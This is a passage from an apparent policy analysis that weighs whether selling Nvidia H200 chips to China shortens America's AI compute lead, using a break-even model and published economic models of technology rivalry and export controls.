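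The effect of a single batch of chips fades, unlike that of steady sales. If China's compute triples every year, a million H200s that raise it by 20 percent now would add only about 2 percent after two years and less than 1 percent after three. By then, the lead lost falls from two months to two or three days. The research gain from one year's sales is only about four days, assuming the weak response. A one-time sale is therefore mainly a gamble that nothing important will happen in the next two years, and the possible gain is very small.

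Exporters have a better argument if timelines are long, because sales might keep China's total compute lower by slowing Huawei's growth, which would put k below 1 in the model. For that to happen, each H200 would have to displace at least 1.7 Ascends, since an average Ascend has about 0.6 times the computing power of an H200. The earlier guess was that Huawei loses one sale for every three Nvidia makes. The ratio could rise once Chinese factories have spare capacity and customers have a real choice, perhaps in the 2030s, but only if Beijing lets Nvidia compete.

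### What the model leaves out

The calculation makes exporting look better than it is, partly because it leaves out Nvidia's markup. Nvidia spends only about 25 cents on production for each dollar of sales. If it passed on a 1.4 percent fall in production cost dollar for dollar, buyers would pay about 0.35 percent less. The figures in the volume column should then be a quarter as large.

The model also leaves out learning across borders. Suppose foreign foundries have made 20 times as many wafers as SMIC, and SMIC learns from them at the weight of 0.14 that Goldberg and colleagues estimated. SMIC's experience is then 1 + 0.14 × 20 = 3.8 times its own output. Doubling that output would raise its experience by only 26 percent, so an m of 2 would have the effect of an m of 1.26.

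Goldberg and colleagues caution that companies can cut a country off from frontier technology, and that the country then learns much less from others. SMIC would then depend more on its own practice, and m would matter more. They also found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. That would mean restrictions on tools and know-how hurt China more than the extra practice helps it.

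Other factors the model omits favour exporting. It counts chips but not how well developers use them, and the controls seem to have pushed Chinese developers towards methods that save compute. If a restricted developer gets 20 percent more from each chip, that reduces the American lead by as much as a million H200s would. But Chinese developers presumably publish some of these methods, and American developers can then use them too.

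The model also leaves out retaliation, military uses of AI, and the influence a seller can gain by attaching conditions to chip sales. That influence could matter a good deal in third countries, but it cannot easily be converted into months of lead, because a safety condition might be valuable even if the lead shrank.

### Published models of technology rivalry

Economists have built much fuller models of how export controls affect rival countries. None covers AI chips specifically, but they include effects that the break-even test misses.

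Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, modelled 17 major economies and the rest of the world, with 23 industries. In their model, a larger export market gives companies more reason to do research, and countries gain knowledge from the goods they import. Using patent citations from 1996 to 2019, they estimated that 10 percent more trade increases the flow of knowledge by about 3 percent.

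They then simulated American export controls as a 30 percent tax on exports to China from industries with military uses. Real income fell by 0.39 percent in China and 0.06 percent in the United States. In computers and electronics, the industry closest to AI chips, China's technology level fell by 2.2 percent and America's by 0.1 percent. American research in that industry fell by 1.1 percent, as supporters of exporting would expect, but China lost more from the missing knowledge. With a 100 percent tax, China's technology in the industry fell by 4.6 percent while America's rose slightly. In a June 2026 version, Ma and colleagues again find that export controls slow technological progress in both countries.

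In this model, if the American government cares only about American income, its best policy is to subsidize exports to China in industries such as information technology, which raises real income by 3.95 percent in the United States and 6.49 percent in China. If it also wants to lower China's income, its best policy is to tax exports so heavily that they stop. The break-even test measures relative compute, which builds in an aim of this second kind, so someone who cares about total prosperity should not use it to choose a trade policy.

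The model's trade data cover whole industries and end before the AI boom. AI chips also differ from the average electronic product because they directly supply compute, and the model leaves out what buyers can do with that compute. Including it would strengthen the case for restricting exports to China.

In an October 2025 version of *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a paper on technology licensing between countries, Lam and Santacreu found no reason for export controls if a government cares only about consumption. They found that controls can be worthwhile if it also values technological leadership. But if tighter controls make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy is between free trade and a total ban. The abstract of the July 2026 revision doesn't mention export controls, so these findings may be provisional.

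*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao 2024), which models competition among chip foundries, provides the best support for Huang's worry about building up a rival. In the model, a company behind the leader pays 22 percent of the leader's unit cost of research to reach the same technology. In Miao's simulations, limits on foreign foundries' investment in China can help lagging Chinese companies catch up by securing the home market for them when trade breaks down. That market is large, since China accounts for about 22 percent of world demand for advanced chips.

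Whether this happens in Miao's model depends on how well the restrictions also stop technology from spreading. Foundries catch up slowly in any case because they almost never skip a generation. The simulation is about where foundries build factories, and a ban on selling finished chips could have a weaker effect while SMIC cannot buy the best tools.

*Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) shows that a government can have an incentive to steer another country's research even when companies are already choosing their research efficiently. Companies look ahead when they decide what to research, so the policies they expect also matter. As noted earlier, lifting the ban may do little to slow Chinese chipmakers while they expect the ban to return, which is another reason to expect a low m.

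Lam and Santacreu's middle course resembles a proposal in AI Frontiers to match the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself and cap the number sold. In the break-even model, a cap that held k at 1.05 would let China buy about 235,000 H200s, or 2 percent of the chips Nvidia made in 2025 and 2026. Those sales would shorten the lead by roughly two weeks and add a few days' worth of research progress.
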